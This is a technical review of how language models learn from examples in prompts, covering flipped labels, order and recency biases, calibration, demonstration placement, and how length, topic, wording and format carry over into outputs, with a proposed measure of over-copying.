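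| Dataset | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Answers that followed the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| News topics (AG News) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

The model followed about half of the flips on film reviews and fewer on tasks with more than two labels. On film reviews, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the model might have followed more of the flips if the prompt had included more examples. The prompt also began with an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG. This conflicted with the flipped examples, so a model that answered with the true label was following the instruction.

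Recent results differ on how hard it is for models to learn flipped labels. On a yes-or-no task about whether directions lead back to the start, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone did very badly with reversed answers, while fine-tuning helped a lot. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed far more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned flipped labels from examples, including some with under 1.5 billion weights and some that are not ordinary transformers. The flipped tasks in that paper relied on information in the prompt, not on stored facts. Together with Kossen and colleagues' results, this suggests that a small model can follow flipped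 labels to some degree, depending on the task and the number of examples.

Training can also improve a model's ability to follow new label conventions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the small SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises, written from real documents, that define a label and then use it. Its accuracy rose on three unseen datasets whose prompts used made-up or swapped labels. The exercises did not improve its ability to build words like "wug-or-nak", so following a new label convention appears to be a separate skill.

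Newer base models still pick up the set of labels readily. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" with labels drawn at random from five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would ignore such varied nonsense, so the result counts against the account of Xie and colleagues. That seems too strong, because eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too, even if they give no clue about which word.

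Most of these models are much smaller than the assistants people now use, but the leading assistants also often followed false examples in Li and colleagues' test of false theories. Greater ability doesn't seem to stop models from following false examples and may make them better at it.

### A mistake or an unusual rule

When a label contradicts common sense, its author may have made a mistake or may be using the word in an unusual way. Halawi and colleagues give an example of a mistake. A novice programmer who prompts a coding model with insecure code tends to get insecure code back, because the model picks up the errors along with the program's purpose. Studies of flipped labels mostly test the case of unusual usage, since they score a model on whether it adopts the reversed rule.

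Suppose someone at the shop sorts customers' messages into "positive" and "negative" and puts a few in a prompt. One reads, "Thank you for the quick delivery. Sadly the kettle leaks, so could you send another?" The label is "positive". There are at least three readings:

- "Positive" means that the customer is satisfied, and this label is a slip.
- "Positive" means that the customer is polite.
- "Positive" means that the message contains a complaint, much as a positive medical test means that the doctor found the disease.

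Other kinds of message separate them:

| Message | Satisfaction | Politeness | Complaint found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite complaint | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Rude complaint | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Polite praise | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Rude praise | Positive | Negative | Negative |

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence it takes to change the most likely reading. Say satisfaction starts at 90%, politeness at 8% and complaint-finding at 2%, and the reviewer gets 5% of labels wrong, independently. After one polite complaint marked "positive", satisfaction falls to 32%, while politeness rises to 54% and complaint-finding to 14%. After a second, satisfaction is at 2% and politeness at 78%. Adding a rude complaint marked "negative" raises politeness to 96%.

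A learner that expects 5% of the labels to be wrong would stop reading them as being about satisfaction after a couple that don't fit. One that expects 30% to be wrong would need more, and one that allows for no errors would stop at the first. A learner usually can't tell from the prompt how careful its author was.

Mistakes also tend to repeat. If the reviewer only skims the opening words, she will label every polite complaint "positive" and every rude message "negative", including rude praise. Her labels will then match those of someone sorting by politeness, and more examples labelled the same way won't show which rule she intended. An instruction from her can, such as "Judge whether the customer is happy, not how they put it." The purpose of the labels would help too. If the shop phones everyone in the "negative" pile, the customer with the leaking kettle probably belongs in it.

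## Order, balance and position of examples

The person sorting the shop's messages into "positive" and "negative" also has to paste her examples in some order. Suppose she cleared one pile before the other, so the prompt lists two positive messages and then two negative ones. She meant nothing by it. A reader who applied Bayes' rule to independent examples would ignore it too, because the likelihood is a product, which comes out the same in any order:

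P(x₁, x₂ | h) = P(x₁ | h) × P(x₂ | h) = P(x₂ | h) × P(x₁ | h)

Four examples have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and all 24 should lead to the same answer.

A language model learns from text in which order matters. A page of reviews that has turned from praise to complaints will probably continue with complaints, and a line in a diary or log usually has more in common with the line above it than with one ten pages back. Training on such text does little to teach a model that order is irrelevant in a list of labelled messages. Attention also draws only on earlier tokens, so the first example affects how the model processes the second, but not the reverse.

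### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four labelled film reviews and tried every order of each set on a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Even with only two examples, the model got 88.5% right when a negative review came before a positive one, and 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped.

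They attributed much of this instability to three biases. Majority-label bias is the tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the prompt. When the task was to complete facts, such as where somebody was born, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the examples, though repeating one was correct only 24.7% of the time. This bias can make one example worse than none. On a task with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating that example's topic.

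Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the tendency to repeat the most common answer. After three positive reviews and then one negative review, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test reviews were positive. On the fact task, it repeated the answers of the first and second examples about 8 percentage points too often, the third example's answer 14 points too often, and the fourth's 16 points too often.

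Common-token bias makes a model favour words that are frequent in its training text. On the 14-topic task, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the test set had equal numbers of each. It did this with no examples in the prompt, so a prompt's author may bias the model toward a category just by giving it a more common name.

Majority-label bias counted as an error in these tests because the labels in the test set were balanced. If an author pastes in her last ten messages and nine are "positive", a reader could fairly expect most of the next messages to be positive too. If she had instead picked the ten to illustrate the two labels, the prompt would look the same, but the split would be an accident.

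### Calibration

The biases mostly shift a model's answers in one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "Positive" too often for one prompt. The model had ranked the reviews well and only the cut-off was wrong, since accuracy reached 94% when they accepted "Positive" only at a probability of at least 68%.

Finding the right cut-off usually takes labelled cases. Contextual calibration estimates it without any, by replacing the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". The probabilities that the model then gives to the labels, p_cf, measure the bias of that particular prompt. For a real query with probabilities p, the method computes

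q(y) = p(y) / p_cf(y)

for each label y and picks the label with the largest result.

In the paper's example, a prompt with one negative and one positive review gives the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Suppose the same prompt then scores a real review 58% positive and 42% negative, so the uncalibrated answer is "Positive". Calibration divides each score by the matching "N/A" probability, which gives 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer becomes "Negative". With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

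With eight examples, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-weight model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. With four examples, it raised the 175-billion-weight model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. It made no real difference to the largest model on film reviews, where accuracy was already above 95%. Calibration worked with many empty inputs. In one test, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 79.3% with a string of random letters as the empty input, and 69.1% with the word "the".

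The method assumes that an input without content should be equally likely to get any label, which suits a balanced test set. But if nine in ten of the shop's messages are positive, calibration removes useful information along with the bias.

### The same examples in 24 orders

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters on all 24 orders of four example film reviews. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Accuracy generally varied less in larger models, but it still varied on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences. More examples raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation between orders.

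No order was good for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next size down. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders on GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights had a correlation of only 0.05. None of the six ways of arranging two positive and two negative labels did well across models either. Recency bias alone doesn't easily explain this, because it would predict that prompts ending in two negatives do badly on every model. Zhao and colleagues had measured recency bias on the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3, and its strength may differ between models.

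Calibration raised accuracy in these tests but left a wide spread between orders. Most of the bad orders did share one symptom, which was that the model gave nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this symptom to choose orders without labelled data. They had the model invent new inputs, threw away the labels it attached to them, and measured how evenly each order spread its answers over the possible labels:

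entropy = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of the invented inputs that receive label y. An order that leads the model to call 95% of them positive scores 0.29 bits, while one that splits them evenly scores 1 bit. Keeping the four orders with the highest entropy improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average across 11 tasks, so 50% would become 56.5%. The 175-billion-weight GPT-3 scored 93.9% on film reviews with or without this selection. Like calibration, the method favours balanced answers, even when the real cases are not balanced.

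### Order against choice of examples

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how much accuracy varies with the order of the examples and with the choice of examples. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples, put every set in the same ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. Order sensitivity is the average standard deviation in accuracy when the examples stay the same and the order changes, and selection sensitivity is the average standard deviation when the order stays the same and the examples change.

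The averages across 15 models were 1.97 percentage points for order and 2.25 for selection. The table shows some of the individual results, also in percentage points.

| Model | Changing the order | Changing the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten random orders would typically be about 6 points apart. Zhao and colleagues reported a much larger gap of 39 points, but that was an extreme case with four examples. Li and colleagues used 8 to 28 examples, with each label equally represented in the classification prompts. Part of the spread Li and colleagues found may also be chance, because a new order changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the total will vary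 a little even if neither order is better. GPT-5-nano was the only commercial model they tested.

Li and colleagues conclude that the order of examples deserves as much attention as their selection. That is reasonable for the selection they tested, which replaced one random set of examples with another from the same dataset. Replacing the owner's three refund replies with three replies on different topics is a much bigger change, because it rules out some interpretations of what she wants, while reordering the refund replies rules out none.

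### Moving the whole block

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept the examples in the same order and moved them as a block. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou placed the same five examples at the start or end of the system prompt, at the start of the user's message, or at its end, after the question. They tested ten open models, the largest with 72 billion weights, on eight tasks that included classification, arithmetic and summarising.

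Examples at the start of the system prompt helped most on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they raised accuracy by 18 points over a prompt with no examples. On question-answering tasks, moving the examples from their usual position at the start of the user's message to after the question changed more than 30% of the answers without improving accuracy. The paper gives the largest effect as 6, 20 and 50 points in different places, so its size is unclear.

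Larger models' answers generally changed less when the examples moved. On an entailment task, moving the examples from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed fewer than 10% of answers from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 and more than 20% from the 3-billion-weight version. The best position also depended on the model and the task. On school arithmetic, the 70-billion-weight model did far better with the examples after the question. Nearly all summaries changed when the examples moved there, but this figure is less meaningful because a summary counted as changed if its word-overlap score against a reference shifted by more than 0.05.

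The comparison changes both the position of the examples and the role of the message containing them. A developer who puts examples in the system prompt probably wants them to apply to every later request, while examples in a user's message may apply only to that request. Examples placed after a question could look like more cases to answer. So the placement of the block, unlike the order of examples within it, may reflect a choice by the author, and a model that responds to it isn't always making a mistake.

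### Examples that contain reasoning

Research on prompts with dozens or hundreds of examples had found that order matters less as the number of examples grows, but most of it used classification or simple questions. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts in which each example also contained a reasoning trace, such as the worked solution to a maths problem. They ran each set of examples in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. The standard deviation stayed low for classification, but for maths it grew as they added examples, both for Qwen2.5 14B and for Qwen3 14B, which generates reasoning before it answers.

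They repeated the maths test with newly drawn examples, and the result was less clear. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model and subject | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

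Only Qwen2.5 shows a steady rise, and the standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from only five orders. Llama was very sensitive to order, but it solved only 22 to 33% of the problems. When the examples were solutions that Llama itself had generated, its spread dropped to between 0.7 and 1.6 points, even though those solutions had wrong answers. Order may therefore matter most when a model has trouble following the examples. Li and colleagues, using 8 maths examples per prompt, also found less order sensitivity in maths than in classification. Including reasoning in the examples doesn't seem to be enough to make order important.

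### Searching for a better order

A prompt writer with enough labelled cases can test different orders. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on held-out labelled cases and kept the best. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, and about 250 labelled cases worked nearly as well as 1,000. The best order for one set of maths problems did no better than an average random order on another set.

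The number of possible orders soon becomes too large for this. Eight examples have 40,320, and 16 have about 21 trillion. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, search more efficiently with the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way of assigning probabilities to rankings. Each example gets a weight w, and the model fills the positions one at a time, choosing among the remaining examples in proportion to their weights. With three examples A, B and C weighted 4, 2 and 1,

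P(A, B, C) = 4/7 × 2/3 × 1/1 ≈ 0.38

The method starts with equal weights, samples a batch of orders, and scores them on labelled cases. It keeps the best fifth, adjusts the weights to make those orders more probable, and repeats. A single set of weights can't represent a rule such as "if A comes first, B should come second", so one version combines four sets. At the end, the method samples several orders and picks the one that scores best on separate labelled cases.

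The next table shows average accuracy over five classification tasks, with 8 and 32 examples. The random search tested as many orders as the Plackett-Luce method did.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, 8 examples | Qwen2.5 7B, 32 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 8 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 72.6% | 74.3% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| Entropy | 72.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
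| Random search | 74.8% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 78.0% |
| Plackett-Luce, four sets | 76.1% | 76.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Random search, which doesn't use the results of one batch to choose the next, still gave roughly half or more of the improvement. The entropy method did little for these models, but this version may differ from the one Lu and colleagues used. Batorski and Swoboda describe it as favouring confident answers, whereas Lu and colleagues chose the orders with the highest entropy. The Plackett-Luce method also works where there is no fixed list of labels. On school arithmetic with four examples, it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 35.5% to 40.9%. Batorski and Swoboda haven't tried it on models with more than 8 billion weights, and each new task needs its own search.

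Other methods avoid choosing an order. *Order Matters* (2024), a paper on models that handle both images and text, describes one that splits a prompt with n examples into n one-example prompts and runs them in parallel. Order then can't matter, but the model can't compare examples within a prompt. In the film and restaurant reviews that Si and colleagues used, for example, a single positive film review labelled 1 doesn't show whether 1 means "positive" or "film", so the model needs another example to tell.

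An author could instead keep the examples together, run the query in several random orders and average the label probabilities:

p̄(y) = (1/K) × Σ p(y | query, order k)

This evens out recency bias but not majority-label or common-token bias, which are present in every order. It also takes K times as much compute.

### When the order is deliberate

All the permutation studies above used orders that nobody had intended. But a teacher who sets out worked problems usually has a sequence in mind, and Chung and colleagues tested whether a model can benefit from one. They used a separate model to convert each example into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An order of examples is then a path through these points, e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, and the turn at each point is the angle between one step and the next:

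θᵢ = the angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

A path with small turns moves gradually from one kind of problem to another. Among random orders of 128 maths examples, accuracy tended to be higher when the path was smoother (the correlation between total turning and accuracy was −0.547). Chung and colleagues then chose smooth orders deliberately. On geometry with 64 examples, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128 examples the gain was only 0.2 points, and on number theory with 16 examples accuracy fell slightly.

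They also built deliberately jerky orders from the same examples. For Qwen3 14B on number theory with 16 examples, the jerky order scored 79.3%, a smooth one 85.4% and the original order 86.7%. Abrupt changes lowered the score here, and extra smoothness didn't raise it. The measure can't distinguish an easy-to-hard order from its reverse, because a path has the same turns in both directions. It therefore can't detect the progression from basic to advanced ideas found in a textbook, to which Chung and colleagues compare their method.

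A later example can also correct an earlier one. Suppose the shop owner pastes in four replies to refund requests, two offering money back and then two offering store credit. They may be in date order, with a change of policy in the middle, or she may decide case by case and have pasted them in arbitrary order. Say a reader gives a policy change a 10% chance, with either direction equally likely, and otherwise expects the two offers equally often. This sequence has a probability of 1/2 if the policy changed once, and 1/6 if the order is arbitrary, because there are six ways to arrange two replies of each kind. The odds of a change therefore rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. The chance that the next customer should get store credit is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%. With four replies of each kind in the same pattern, that chance would be about 90%.

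It therefore makes sense to give the latest examples some weight when a list might be in date order, but GPT-3 gave them far too much. If the owner's list had three offers of money back and then one of store credit, the same calculation, with a one-in-four chance of credit when the order is arbitrary, would put credit at 39% for the next customer. After the same pattern of labels, three "Positive" and then one "Negative", GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, even though the prompt included the review it was judging. A model with this bias would get the owner's next reply right if her policy had changed, but it would give the same reply if she had only sorted her examples by type. Dates on the replies would distinguish the two cases.

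## How length, topic, wording and format carry over

In most of the experiments so far, the model's answer was either right or wrong. A reply to a customer has a length, topic, wording and layout, and many different replies would work equally well. Researchers who study writing tasks therefore change the examples in a prompt and measure how the model's text changes.

### Length

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, trained a model with 5 billion weights on web text filtered to elementary-school level. They gave it maths problems, such as one in which a boy finds 27 stones, receives 11 more and gives away 13. They included three worked examples for each type of problem and wrote the example solutions in three styles. The longest style explains each step in a sentence, the middle one has only equations, and the shortest has only the final answer.

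| Examples in the prompt | Average length of the model's answers | Correct, elementary-school problems | Correct, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 352 characters | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in full sentences | 374 characters | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Equations only | 99 characters | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Final answers only | 41 characters | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The paper gives 374, 99 and 41 characters as the average length of both the examples and the model's answers. The two averages are unlikely to match exactly in all three cases, and the answer-only example the paper prints, "Answer: 100", has 11 characters, so the figures probably describe only the answers. Even so, the model clearly gave terse answers when the examples were terse.

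The terse answers were also much less accurate. A model can use the steps it has already written to generate the next one, and the shorter styles gave it fewer steps to use. The full-sentence examples raised accuracy by 2.8 points on elementary problems and did not raise it on harder ones. These examples were already close to what the model wrote without examples, so they had little to change. The model copied the style of the example solutions, but it solved few problems that it couldn't solve before.

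Shorter demonstrations can help when the length of answers is limited. *GRAD* (2025) describes a model that writes demonstrations for a second model, whose answers the researchers cut off at 256 tokens. When a retrieval system supplied existing examples as demonstrations instead, many of the second model's answers reached the limit. With the first model's shorter demonstrations, the answers were more concise and fewer were cut off. The two sets of demonstrations differed in content as well as length, so length may not be the only cause.

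The length of an example's input can also affect a model. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, by Schoch and Ji, tests whether a model uses the length of an input as a clue to its label in classification tasks, where the model outputs only a label. Schoch and Ji built prompts with 16 examples, using the shortest available inputs for one label and the longest for the other. They then sorted the test cases into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each label in each group.

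Schoch and Ji found that accuracy fell on test cases whose length didn't match the examples for their label. The effect generally appeared at about eight examples and grew as the number rose to 32. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the two labels' examples was enough to cause it. The effect showed no consistent trend with size across models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. Si and colleagues had found that GPT-3 models followed sentiment over length about 98% of the time, but Schoch and Ji's main results come from tasks designed to be difficult, where a model probably has a weaker grasp of the intended feature.

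They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples in which length predicted the label, then tried to undo the resulting bias by adding examples to the prompt. Sixteen randomly chosen examples counteracted the bias, but 16 examples with the opposite pattern gave the model the opposite bias. If the shop owner's examples of complaints are all long and her examples of praise are all short, a long letter of thanks might get the label "complaint". A random selection of messages would be safer than a deliberate reversal.

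### Topic

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used metaphors to test what three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, take from examples. The prompt began "Here's a list of metaphors", gave three examples, and ended with a new topic, such as nostalgia, for the model to complete as a metaphor. The researchers generated 100 metaphors for each of five topics.

The examples in the ordinary prompt described life as a journey, love as a battlefield and anger as a fire. For nostalgia, the models produced images such as a time machine and a warm blanket. Fortier and colleagues then replaced the examples with three about nature, describing life as a tide, love as a storm and anger as a drought. The models now described nostalgia as "a mist that veils the landscape" or "a garden of memory that thrives on loss". Across the five topics, the images shifted towards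 nature and included seeds, clouds, mist, fog and gardens.

None of those five images was in the examples, so the models had picked up a theme and not just a set of words. Induction heads, which repeat earlier text, could explain a second "tide" but not the mist, unless they are the looser kind that matches similar things. The shift makes sense for a base model, because a list that opens with a tide, a storm and a drought probably continues with more nature. Someone who wanted striking metaphors and happened to pick three about the weather would get a narrower range than she intended.

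A prompt's topic can affect the output even without demonstrations. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this effect semantic leakage and found significant amounts of it in 13 leading models of the time. Their prompts mention an irrelevant detail, such as a person's favourite colour, then ask for something else, such as the person's job.

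A detail about a person can be a weak clue to other things about them, which might justify the model's behavior here. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tests that justification with 246 prompts, each in three versions. The detail and the question concern the same person in two versions and different people in the third, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Henry's taste in animals is no evidence of what Michael likes to eat, but the models' answers still reflected the irrelevant detail. The shop owner's prompt has a similar structure, with three earlier customers' problems placed before a new customer's question.

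Using a larger model may not reduce leakage. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Smilga, which found that larger models leak more. In its own experiment, the 2026 paper gives a model a secret, tells it to hide the secret, and asks for an unrelated piece of writing. A second model then chooses between two options for what the secret was, so guessing would be right half the time. This test is useful for detecting a theme that no single word gives away.

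It is harder to show that a topic has leaked from demonstrations in ordinary work. Xiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning*, had GPT-3.5 turn the abstracts of papers into short lists of highlights. They scored each list by its word overlap with the highlights that the papers' own authors had written:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's words that match the human version, and R is the share of the human version's words that the model's version covers. On papers about artificial intelligence, the score was 34.1 with no examples and averaged 37.2 over four runs with one example, ranging from 36.1 to 39.0 depending on the example. On this dataset, unlike the others, one example did better than several. Xiang and colleagues suspect that extra examples pulled the highlights towards the examples' own content,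 because the examples and the test papers differed a lot. The score can't confirm this because it compares the output only with the human highlights.

### Wording and sentence pattern

In the metaphor experiment, sentence patterns carried over even more reliably than themes. Without examples, the models completed "nostalgia is" in all sorts of ways, including "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother". With three examples, the completions took the examples' form, an image followed by a few words about it, such as "a warm blanket that covers up the past". The nature examples changed the images but not this pattern.

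Fortier and colleagues also varied how familiar the example metaphors were, then counted the images the models used for time.

| Images in the three examples | Time is a river | Time is a thief | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (rollercoaster, drug, storm) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Mixed (journey, garden, microwave) | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Less familiar (library, garden, kettle) | 27% | 2% | 71% |

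No image from the examples became a common answer, but the examples' degree of conventionality did carry over. An author who pastes in clichés should therefore expect clichés, though not the same ones. With the less familiar examples, the other images were spread over 26 kinds, none above 16%. One familiar example in the mixed set was enough to bring back most of the rivers.

Similar outputs may reflect a model's own preferences rather than copying from the examples. Models often wrote "time is a river" when none of the examples contained it, and adding "Sure! Happy to help" to the start of a prompt with no examples made their metaphors more alike than the three examples did.

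Models sometimes copy phrases from the examples. *BARE* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on writing artificial training data from a few examples. Judged by how similar the generated texts were to one another, the base model's were more varied in every domain but one. The paper attributes the exception to the base model repeating phrases from the examples. When writing newsgroup posts, the instruction-tuned model missed at least six of the 20 topics in 500 attempts, while the base model missed only one. The instruction-tuned model was therefore repetitive for some reason other than phrase copying.

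The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off. A single example brings the output's style closer to what the prompt's author wants but can reduce variety, and several examples can lead a model to repeat their patterns.

### Layout and meaningless formatting

Layout includes bullet points, headings, the order of parts and the marks between them. Prompt writers often include examples just to set the layout of the output, and Xiang and colleagues list standardising the output format among their reasons for using examples. But a prompt's layout can also have an unintended effect on how often the model is right.

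Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied details such as spacing, separators and capital letters while keeping the meaning of the prompt the same. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points on some models, though the typical change was smaller. The same review describes a 2024 study in which He and colleagues compared plain text and three structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best everywhere, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

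A later test isolated one character. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, kept the examples and questions fixed and tried 30 different punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between examples. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was:

| Model | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 points |
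| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 points |

The larger model didn't have a smaller gap in this test either. On a set of common-sense questions, the gap was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter one.

The gap between the best and worst of 30 separators depends heavily on the single worst one. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, but scored only 33.0% when the separator was a question mark. That result is about four standard deviations below the average and accounts for more than half of the variance. The other 29 separators averaged about 70.6%. Someone who picks a separator at random for GPT-4o would usually be fine but would have little warning of a bad choice.

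Part of the effect may come from how researchers extract answers from a model's output. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who showed that rigid extraction methods can make a model look more sensitive than it is. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) gives an example. When the prompt asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for JSON (a structured format that programs can read), 85.3% of its outputs began with a code-block marker. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. Accuracy correlated with readability at 0.825 across 140 combinations of model, task and format. Qwen2.5 72B was almost unaffected by format.

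An unreadable answer may still be correct, so these scores don't measure how well a model understood the question. It is still a failure for anyone who feeds the output straight into other software. All the models in these two newer tests date from 2024, and their successors may handle separators better.

Su and colleagues found that telling a model which separator the prompt uses made it more robust, and raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on MMLU by 14.2 points. Without that hint, a line break or an exclamation mark worked well across models. Good separators also led some attention heads to give more weight to the important words in the examples. This suggests that a separator matters because it helps the model find where each example begins and ends. When a model does worse after a question mark, it is responding to something that isn't part of the request, unlike when it follows the examples' layout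 because it treats that layout as part of the request.

### Why authors want the layout but not the topic

Layout is usually the same for every case. If a shop sends its replies as text messages, each one has to be short, whatever the customer asked. Layout is also arbitrary, since nobody can work out from general knowledge that the shop puts the order number on the first line. An author who wants the model to copy the layout therefore keeps it constant across her examples.

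The topic is supposed to change with each new message, but examples often share one by accident, as the three refund replies may. A model that copies whatever its examples have in common will then keep the topic as well as the layout, though the prompt writer meant only the layout to stay the same.

Some authors try to separate style from topic with explicit instructions. A prompt template in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) tells the model to use its examples only as a guide to style, grammar, fluency and sentence structure. It forbids reusing their main entities, events or content, and also forbids paraphrasing, extending or recombining them. The list suggests that a model can copy a topic in many ways, though the template alone doesn't show that the rules work.

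Leakage is probably worse when the new request leaves the topic open. The Sunday question names its subject, so a reply is unlikely to be about mugs. If the owner instead pastes in three slogans about mugs and asks for a new slogan for the shop, the request doesn't name a product, so the new slogan may well be about mugs too. The metaphor experiment also left the topic open, because any image could have stood for nostalgia.

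### A measure of over-copying

Two good replies from the same shop should look alike, so high similarity between an output and the examples doesn't show that a model copied too much. A measure of over-copying should count only the similarity beyond what the task itself would produce. The studies above suggest how to build one. Fortier and colleagues compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. The cosine is close to 1 when the texts have nearly the same meaning. *Guilt by Association* compares each prompt with a control that lacks the irrelevant detail.

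Let E be the author's n examples, e₁ to eₙ, and let C be a set of control examples that have the features she wants copied but vary in the ones she doesn't. For the same query, the model writes y_E after seeing E and y_C after seeing C. Then:

similarity(y, E) = (1/n) × Σ cos(y, eᵢ)

over-copying = similarity(y_E, E) − similarity(y_C, E)

Both outputs are compared with E, so the similarity that any good reply would have to the author's examples cancels out.

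In this example, E is the shop owner's three refund replies. C is three replies of the same length and style, one each about a refund, gift wrapping and delivery times, which she writes for the comparison. The test queries are 50 customer messages unrelated to refunds. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Examples in the prompt | Average similarity of the output to the three refund replies |
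|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Three replies on different topics (C) | 0.50 |
| Three refund replies (E) | 0.62 |

Over-copying is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. A comparison with no examples would have given 0.27, but 0.15 of that comes from style and layout, which she wants and which the mixed replies also supply. If the three refund replies had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, the model would have moved 0.12 / (0.80 − 0.50) = 40% of the way from an ordinary reply to another refund reply.

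She should also check whether the difference could be due to chance. If the over-copying score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the 50 messages, the standard error of the average is 0.2 / √50, or about 0.03. A difference of 0.12 would be about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

A single embedding score mixes topic, wording and style, so a separate score for each feature would be more informative. For length, suppose her examples average 20 words, and the model's outputs average 40 words after control examples of varied length and 26 words after hers. The average length has moved (40 − 26) / (40 − 20) = 70% of the way towards that of her examples. For wording, she could count the five-word phrases that an output shares with E, and subtract the number that the control outputs share with E.

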